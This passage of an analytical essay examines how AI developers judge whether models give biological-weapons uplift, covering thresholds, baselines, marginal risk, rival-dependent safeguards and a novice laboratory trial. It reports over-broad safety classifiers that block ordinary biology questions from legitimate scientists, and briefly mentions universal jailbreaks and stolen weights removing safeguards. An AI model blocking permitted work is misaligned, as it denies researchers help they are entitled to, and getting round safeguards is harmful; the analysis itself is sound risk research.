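|---|---|---|
| Team with a leading specialist | 10% | 20% |
| Team without one | 0.1% | 3% |

The model doubles the chance of success for the team with a specialist, from 10 to 20 per cent, and multiplies it by thirty for the team without one, from 0.1 to 3 per cent. This is significant uplift for both. But the model stays below CB-2 because it does not replace the specialist, since a team with only the model succeeds less often than a team with only the specialist. CB-2 leaves out the team that has both, where the model adds the most to the chance of a catastrophe, ten percentage points.

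Anthropic thought it was much less clear than for earlier models whether this model had crossed the threshold. The strongest piece of evidence that it had came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

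Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to rule out a modest remaining advantage. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Some of the evidence on the other side came from five teams of three that used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Experts who probed the model found that it recombined published knowledge well but seldom produced a new idea. It also carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic considered these weaknesses in ideas and judgment the main reasons for placing the model below the threshold. The company could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would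 work.

Because CB-2 covers the whole process, a serious weakness at one stage can keep a model below the threshold. A real team could hire someone to handle that stage, or buy what it lacked. Anthropic thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Anthropic also resolved its doubts differently for novices and well-resourced teams. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, the novice threshold, but treated the model as if it had because it saw no compelling evidence to the contrary. It judged the model to be near CB-2, the threshold for well-resourced teams, but concluded that it had not crossed it. In terms of inductive risk, Anthropic accepted the risk of a false alarm about novices and of a missed danger from well-resourced teams. It did not explain why the burden of proof should differ between the two.

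Anthropic might have reached a different verdict under the February wording. Its own description of the model seems to meet the requirement of significant help to expert-backed teams, so the verdict would have depended on whether the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. "Not crossed" in June therefore means something different from what it would have meant in April, though the short interval does not show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to get the answer it wanted.

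### What depended on the verdict

The judgment had a limited effect on safeguards. For a model above CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses, and it did much of this for Fable 5 anyway. It added classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of request, to restrict frontier research in biology. When they detect such a request in the Claude app, an older and weaker model answers it. Vetted researchers can apply for access to Fable 5's full abilities.

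For models above CB-2, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do, but it will discuss in its periodic risk reports whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard.

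In the system card, Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. The recommended argument would be difficult to make alongside that concession. Anthropic adds that it does not believe such states are prioritizing the attempt, and it rates the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

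### When both groups cause the same expected deaths

Better estimates of the danger from each group would help a developer choose between them, but would not always settle the matter. The table below applies the earlier formula for expected harm to two groups, with invented numbers and on the assumption that the model does not change how many people try:

| | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Deaths from a success | Added deaths a year |
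|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Well-resourced groups | 0.2 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 10 |

The model adds ten expected deaths a year through each group, so anyone who cares only about expected deaths has no reason to put one group first. But over 5,000 years, the model would lead on average to five extra attacks by novices, each killing 10,000 people, and one by a well-resourced group, killing 50,000.

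Someone who is especially averse to the largest disasters will want to prevent the single attack first. That aversion may be partly factual, because a disaster that overwhelms hospitals or brings down a government will go on to kill more people, and those deaths belong in the estimate. But someone could count all of those deaths and still think it worse for 50,000 people to die at once than in five separate attacks. Someone else might give priority to novices, because they are five times as likely to carry out an extra attack in any given year. More data about pathogens would not settle this disagreement.

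The way a threshold expresses uplift can also favour one type of actor. Suppose that a novice's chance of success rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 and a well-resourced group's from 0.1 to 0.101. Both have gained 0.001, and the expected deaths are the same as before. But the novice is now eleven times as likely to succeed, while the group is only 1 per cent more likely. A threshold that refers to a "substantial" increase in ability will seem to fit the novice much better, unless whoever applies it remembers that the group started with a far higher chance.

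Finally, the example assumes that both groups gain equally from the model, but some evidence suggests they do not. In chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model helped users more if they had more scientific expertise. If well-resourced groups gained three times as much as novices, they would account for 30 expected deaths a year, compared with 10 for novices. The tests do not justify any particular multiple, because they recorded judgments about plans on paper rather than rates of successful attacks.

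### Reasons for putting novices first

One reason to start with novices is that there are so many of them. Anthropic relied on this in May 2025, when it decided that its safeguards for the novice threshold did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The scenarios behind that threshold involved many people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to give that many people access.

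The relevant number is how many attempts a group makes, not how many users it has. If ten million people use a model and one in a hundred million would attempt a mass killing with it in a given year, the expected number of attempts is 0.1 a year, half the invented figure for well-resourced groups. Novices would account for the most expected deaths only if their attempts were frequent enough to outweigh any disadvantage in what they gain from the model and how many people they would kill. Nobody has a reliable figure for any of these quantities.

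A company with millions of customers can't investigate each one, so it needs filters that apply to all of them. But a state that has stolen the model's weights can remove the filters. A company that gives priority to preventing misuse by novices will therefore tend to build good filters before it builds security that can stop a state from stealing the weights.

Another reason is that states have their own scientists and laboratories, and so need a model less. This is convincing for a programme that could already make the weapon, since a model can hardly raise a chance of success that is close to 1. It is much less convincing for new weapons, which even experts may fail to make. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances, which is direct evidence against this argument. The argument also doesn't cover well-resourced groups that are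 not states, or groups that have money and competent graduates but no leading specialists.

States may have reasons not to attack, such as fear of retaliation or of infecting their own people. These fears would lead them to make fewer attempts, which is separate from how much a model would help them. A private group that expects to die in its own attack has less reason for either fear.

Third, refusing to give an amateur detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus usually does them little harm, but a filter strict enough to hinder expert attackers will also obstruct legitimate scientists such as vaccine researchers, who ask many of the same questions. This has happened with Fable 5. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions sends users to the older model. Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision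 to launch sooner, and says it will make the classifiers more precise.

This is the strongest of the three reasons, but it concerns the harm done by a false alarm and does not show that expert misuse is less dangerous. A developer can also reduce that harm without ignoring misuse by experts, by giving vetted scientists fuller access, as Anthropic plans to do. The scheme will work less well for a scientist at a small or unfamiliar institution, who may be unable to prove that her work is legitimate. Others decide, without her input, how much inconvenience she should accept to help prevent an attack, and that decision is also a value judgment.

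### How developers explain the choice

The Frontier Model Forum supports the novice threshold mainly by citing agreement among the member companies and the people from universities, industry and government whom it consulted. It found full consensus only on low-skilled actors, though it says other thresholds may also be important. This consensus is good evidence that specialists take novice misuse seriously, but it does not establish that novices are more dangerous than experts, because people can agree that one risk matters while disagreeing about a larger one.

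Companies describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that developers must use their own judgment about how much that is. What counts as significant can also vary by actor. Saving an expert six months may be significant if it lets her build a weapon she otherwise couldn't, but trivial if she would have succeeded anyway.

Anthropic admits uncertainty mostly about whether a particular model has reached a threshold, and less about whether the threshold covers the right people. On that second question, it says only that it has in mind "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". Judging which teams are realistic depends largely on intelligence about would-be attackers, which governments have and AI companies mostly do not.

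## The baseline: how much risk a model adds, and to what

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds over a baseline, so it depends on which baseline the developer chooses, even though the total risk stays the same. A new model may add a lot to what a novice could do with a library, a little to what she could do with last year's model, and nothing to what she could do with a rival's model that she can download for free.

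### Baselines in use

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the comparison is roughly with a search engine and published papers. OpenAI gives no baseline date for its threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats, or for its cyber thresholds.

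The 2021 baseline probably still stands. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it made its announcement about Astra, despite the rewrite that Constantin reported. At the end of October it rated a new biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, as High under the same framework, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI could have kept the levels and changed the baseline date, but there is no sign that it did.

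The 2023 baseline in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold includes GPT-4, which came out in March of that year. Help that GPT-4 could give therefore counts as uplift under OpenAI's earlier baseline but not under Anthropic's, though the two thresholds concern different actors.

Other baselines change over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

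| Baseline | Who uses it | What it treats as background |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of a fixed past year | OpenAI (2021) and Anthropic (2023) | Whatever people could do by that year |
| Existing tools without frontier AI | OpenAI, when it decides which dangers to track | Search engines, published research, laboratory equipment |
| The company's own previous model | Some developers, according to Ziosi and colleagues | The risk from that company's earlier releases |
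| Competitors' models | Some developers, according to Ziosi and colleagues | The risk from other companies' releases |
| Every other route to the same harm | Meta, whose approach the Frontier Model Forum cites | Any harm that someone could cause by other means |

The second row comes from OpenAI's "net new" test. OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that people could not cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, but without frontier AI. This baseline is close to what someone could do with the internet alone. OpenAI also considers the scale, the attacker and the cost, so a harm that a state could already cause still counts as new if a lone novice could now cause it.

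The last row is more demanding. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which a company lists outcomes it will not tolerate, writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a scenario. Taken literally, "uniquely enable" excludes a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 5 to 45 per cent, because some novices succeed without it. It may also exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, since neither is unique once the other exists.

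A baseline can also be either the past or the present as it would have been without AI. Anthropic has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, and a doubling of the pace of progress can trigger it. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been without them, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Using the past as the baseline is sensible for that purpose, but it would be a poor choice for biological weapons. If a model cancelled out the effect of better defences, the number of attacks would stay the same, but people would die whom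 those defences would have saved.

Even a clearly stated baseline may play little part in the tests. To classify GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI used evaluations with pass marks, including one of 80 per cent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Infobae reports that the model scored 85 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and that it passed the mark on three of four evaluations. Such a score does not measure how much more a novice could do with the model than with the tools of 2021, so whoever set the pass mark had to judge what score would correspond to meaningful help beyond those tools. OpenAI treats the scores as indications and bases its final decision on all the evidence.

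### Ten small releases

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters most when models improve in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5 per cent chance of making a weapon without AI, that each of ten releases without safeguards adds 4 percentage points, and that a developer must add safeguards if a model adds more than 5 points.

| Release | Novice's chance of success | Points added since the previous release | Points added since the start |
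|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 5% | | |
| 1 | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13% | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 17% | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 45% | 4 | 40 |

The second release crosses the threshold if the baseline is the starting point, but no release ever crosses it if the baseline is the previous release, even though the novice ends up nine times as likely to succeed. If one novice tries every ten years and a success kills 10,000 people, each release adds 40 expected deaths a year, and the total rises from 50 to 450. A developer who resets the baseline with every release has accepted each increase without ever deciding that 450 deaths a year is tolerable.

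A moving baseline also makes the result depend on how often a company releases models. One release that added 8 points would cross the threshold, but the same improvement spread over two releases would not. This can happen even if the company doesn't split a release on purpose. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever.

The total is even easier to miss when two companies alternate releases. Each can truthfully report that every model it released added only 4 points to what was already on the market. Comparing each model with the same company's previous one would show a rise of 8 points, but a company's first model has no predecessor and would need another baseline.

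As in the comparison of novices with well-resourced groups, equal additions can look unequal when expressed as ratios. The first and tenth releases each add 4 to the novice's chance, but the first raises it by 80 per cent, from 5 to 9, and the tenth by only about 10 per cent, from 41 to 45.

After the second release, the fixed baseline gives the same result for every model, so it cannot distinguish a 13 per cent chance from a 45 per cent one unless the developer adds higher thresholds. It also counts improvements with other causes as AI's contribution. If cheaper laboratory equipment alone would have raised the novice's chance to 15 per cent by the tenth release, AI is responsible for only 30 of the 40 points measured against the fixed baseline. A baseline of today's tools without AI would avoid this mistake, but it becomes harder to reconstruct as AI is built into search engines and laboratory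 software.

### The criticism of marginal risk

Ziosi and colleagues consider the growing reliance on marginal risk one of the open problems in the field. They define marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, following a 2025 paper by Williams and others, which they also cite on comparing a model with competitors' models. Their main worry is a "boiling frog" dynamic, a phrase they credit to Alaga and Chen, in which the total risk from all developers rises without anyone detecting it. They argue that comparisons with competitors and the lack of a baseline common to all companies can make this worse and create a false sense of safety.

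The example above shows that such drift is possible, but not that it has happened. The criticism applies much less to thresholds that use a fixed baseline year, such as 2021 or 2023. It is strongest where a company uses a rival's latest model to justify its own release.

Marginal comparisons are not unusual. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A developer under such a rule could not have made even the second release in the example, because a 13 per cent chance is worse than a 9 per cent one. The drift comes from allowing up to 5 extra percentage points at every release, so a rule that compared each model with the last one but allowed no increase would prevent it.

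British nuclear regulators instead use an absolute limit. They consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Each plant has to meet the same standard regardless of how the previous one performed, though the total risk still grows with the number of plants. AI developers would find such a limit hard to apply because, as Koessler and colleagues argued, nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Marginal risk is popular partly because a difference between two groups in a trial is easier to measure than the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

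Ziosi and colleagues classify the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, their category for problems where people broadly agree on what to do. This seems optimistic, because developers with different baselines may also disagree about how much of the total risk each should have to answer for, and better implementation would not resolve that disagreement.

### If an equal model is already free

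The best argument for measuring marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents nothing if an equally capable one is freely available. In the example, a company that refuses to make the tenth release will not reduce the novice's chance of success below 45 per cent if a rival has already published the weights of an equivalent model. The refusal would only deprive the company's customers, including medical researchers, of a useful tool.

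The cut-off formula from the argument about inductive risk leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm if the model were the only one of its kind. The developer should then add safeguards once the probability of danger reaches 1 per cent. If a free equivalent makes a miss only a hundredth as bad, the cut-off rises to about 50 per cent. If the equivalent means that the developer's choice makes no difference to attackers, no probability is high enough to justify safeguards.

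This is a good argument, and a developer that ignored it would impose burdens for no benefit. But it holds only if the other model gives as much help with the dangerous task and the same people can use it. Two models with the same abilities can give very different amounts of help. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae reports that when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent on the test of biological risk and Astra scored 63.3 per cent. Comparing the answers that users receive would therefore show some marginal risk that comparing the models' underlying abilities would not. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations that it has approved, so neither comparison alone shows how much the release helps an attacker.

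It also matters whether the rival's model will remain available. A company can still add filters to a model or withdraw it if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not once it has published the weights. Ziosi and colleagues cite, as an initial step, a framework by Kapoor and others for comparing the risk from open models with the risk from closed models and from sources other than AI.

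The defence is weakest when the rival's model does not exist yet. Suppose two companies are each about to finish a model that would raise the novice's chance from 5 to 45 per cent, and each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to release its own. Each calculates that its release will make a difference only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so it expects to add 4 points on average (10 per cent of 40). That is below the 5-point line, so both release. Each company's forecast comes true because the other acted on its own forecast, and the novice's chance rises by 40 points.

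Even if a rival is certain to release its model in six months, that may be a weaker reason to release now than it seems. Releasing now still exposes the public to the higher risk for those six months, which governments might have used to stockpile vaccines.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's framework provides for the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards that it requires of itself, but only under these conditions:

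- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would "first rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, so a rumour about a competitor would not be enough.

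The condition about overall risk rests on the value judgment that a developer is responsible for the difference its own decision makes. If attackers can already use the rival's unguarded model, weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little risk, so the condition is easy to meet. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival goes further. OpenAI must keep some safeguards even if they would stop no one, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's stated reason is to avoid a race to the bottom, a concern beyond the immediate effect.

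How well the clause would work depends on who else adopts it. Two developers with the clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But a single developer without the clause could lower the minimum for everyone else. If that developer's safeguards stopped 20 per cent of attackers, a company with the clause could weaken its safeguards from stopping 90 per cent to stopping 21 per cent and still be "more protective".

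Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who review each model, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires public acknowledgement when OpenAI changes the required safeguards, but not for this routine review. A rival's model could therefore change the outcome of a close case without any announcement.

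### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with two lists. One contains the safeguards Anthropic expects to maintain whatever other companies do. The other contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone.

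Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

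The policy still contains promises to delay, but only for models that Anthropic calls highly capable. Since April 2026, that has meant models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger the promises.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
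| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A rival is close and has weak protections | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Tying standards to what rivals do can therefore raise them as well as lower them. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover.

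*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a supporter who had pushed for the change from within Anthropic, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, though the essay accepts that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. This is a fair point about the wording, but the change still matters because the policy as written now lets Anthropic continue without adequate safeguards, which previously would have required rewriting a public promise.

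Anthropic has set conditions on its use of arguments from marginal risk. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how far the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from models others have already released. This promise addresses the "boiling frog" problem because Anthropic must still acknowledge the total risk when it argues that its own share is small, but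 it does not set a level of total risk too high to continue.

### Responsibility for a shared harm

Anthropic's old policy rested on the view that a developer must keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever anyone else does. The new one allows a developer to add to a risk it considers too high if stopping would leave the world no safer. Anthropic also goes further than the defence based on free models by arguing that a pause might do harm, rather than merely achieve nothing, because it would remove a careful developer from the frontier.

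Part of that claim is a prediction, and a difficult one, because it depends on how much Anthropic's safety research helps, whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did, and whether a pause would prompt governments to act. Anthropic also earns its revenue by continuing to develop models. In July 2026, it still said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a September pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", and calls for shared standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a time without waiting for the others, but not that it could do so for long.

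The rest is a judgment about responsibility that no prediction can settle. Someone could accept all of Anthropic's predictions about its rivals and still hold that a company should not build a model it considers too dangerous, just as a doctor may refuse to take part in an execution that a colleague will carry out anyway. A person who cares only about how many people die will find this refusal pointless, since the prisoner dies either way. But in the earlier example of two companies, that person has to explain who is responsible for the 40 points when neither company would have changed anything by holding back once the other had released.

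The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model before it can relax its safeguards, so the safeguards stay if it is unsure. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its rivals' caution. It expects to be unsure in many cases, because companies seldom know how close their competitors are, and in those cases it would have no duty to delay.

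## A laboratory trial with novices: what counts as evidence of uplift

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices is to give it to some of them, withhold it from others and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people in a working laboratory. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) They tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so their results are weak evidence of how dangerous current models are. But they published enough detail to show how the same measurements can support opposite conclusions.

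### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. This baseline was close to the one in OpenAI's novice threshold, which is the tools available in 2021.

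Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the five tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved no dangerous pathogen. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

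The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The full results were as follows (most of the rates are worked out from the published differences and ratios):

| Task | AI group | Internet group | P value |
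|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.76 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if AI made no difference. None of the P values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

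The AI group seems to have made more partial progress. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step in 21 cases. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The models gave usable instructions for that task but often made mistakes about which DNA to use in assembly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

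These results surprised many experts, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

### How easily the trial could miss a real effect

"No significant difference" would be reassuring if the trial had been likely to detect a dangerous difference. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, but they assumed that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. So few people finished that the actual power was much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would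 have been 73 per cent.

The test would raise a false alarm at most one time in twenty, but would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. Few people worried about pandemics would choose that balance. It comes partly from conventions that suit drug trials, and the researchers based their analysis plan on pharmaceutical guidelines. In a drug trial, a false alarm can put a useless drug on the market, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence of an effect. When the effect is a danger, the same demand protects the developer from unnecessary safeguards and leaves the public with more of the risk.

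The researchers could have accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects. By a rough calculation, a significance level of 20 per cent would have raised the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from about 36 to 65 per cent. It would not have changed the main result, because the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. But the result for growing cells, with a P value of 0.06, would have counted as statistically significant.

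That verdict also depends on which participants one counts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group and 63 per cent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (P = 0.025). Researchers normally count everyone they assigned to a group, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis, because dropouts from one group may differ from dropouts from the other. But someone interested in determined attackers might care more about the participants who kept coming.

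Testing several tasks also gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. Four independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 19 per cent of the time. Researchers can correct for this by requiring a lower P value on each test, but that makes them more likely to miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose not to, arguing that each task involves a different skill and a correction would be "overly conservative".

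Even the success rates depended on pass marks that the researchers had to choose. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the small quantities of material they had supplied limited how much anyone could produce. The 18 and 12 per cent in the table are rates of reaching this lower mark. The researchers made the change before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

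### Two verdicts from the same data

After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. This is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility that AI makes success less likely.

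A simple approximation turns this interval into the probability of any given uplift. It assumes that the logarithm of the uplift, *u*, follows a bell curve. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve has its centre at 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The probability that AI more than doubles the chance of success is then

$$P(u > 2) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - 0.331}{0.323}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.12) \approx 0.13$$

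where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The same method gives an 85 per cent probability of at least some uplift, which matches the 85.5 per cent that Hong and colleagues report from their full model.

Whether 13 per cent is enough to require safeguards depends on the cut-off, which the argument from inductive risk derived from the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm. The table applies three cost ratios to several levels of uplift that a developer might consider dangerous:

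| Uplift considered dangerous | Probability | A miss costs the same as a false alarm (cut-off 50%) | 9 times as much (cut-off 10%) | 99 times as much (cut-off 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 85% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| More than 1.5 times | 41% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| More than 2 times | 13% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| More than 2.8 times | 1.5% | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
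| More than 5 times | Below 0.01% | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

Two developers who agree that a doubling is dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks they are equally bad. They can also disagree because they set the threshold at different levels of uplift, even if they weigh the two errors the same way. The figures near the bottom of the table are the least reliable because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so the gap between 1.5 and 1 per cent is too uncertain to base a decision on.

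The conclusion also depends on whether "uplift" refers to one task or to the whole sequence. For completing all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On this measure, the probability of a doubling falls to about 7 per cent, so the developer with a 10 per cent cut-off no longer adds safeguards. The whole sequence seems more relevant to an attack, which needs every step to work. But an attacker would have to do more than the core tasks, since the researchers had provided the laboratory and its supplies.

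Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. This summary is fair if "substantially" means roughly tripling, since their interval makes an uplift above 2.62-fold unlikely. It is less fair if a 50 per cent rise counts as substantial, because under the approximation there is a 41 per cent chance of a rise at least that large.

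They also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help, though the participants who used AI most were not significantly more successful.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had tested in its own uplift trial before releasing it in May 2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such trials were uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison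 of seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run one.

The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a 2.53-fold uplift. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a 1.70-fold uplift. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic compared these results with two figures. It considered an uplift of 5 or more a "significant additional risk", and thought an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at "acceptable levels". It attributed both figures to a "threat analysis" but did not explain in the system card how the analysis produced them or what made a level of risk acceptable. Anthropic kept some of its thresholds and results private because they were sensitive. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold details about weapons, but a weaker one for not saying how much risk Anthropic would accept.

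Participants in this trial could hardly have reached the upper figure. With the control group at 25 per cent, even a perfect score would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too.

The uplift of 2.53 was also quite uncertain. Anthropic reports both averages with a margin of ±13 percentage points. If those margins describe the uncertainty of the averages, the uplift could plausibly have been from 1.3 to 6.3. If they describe how much individual scores varied, the range is narrower, from about 2 to 3.3, but still includes 2.8.

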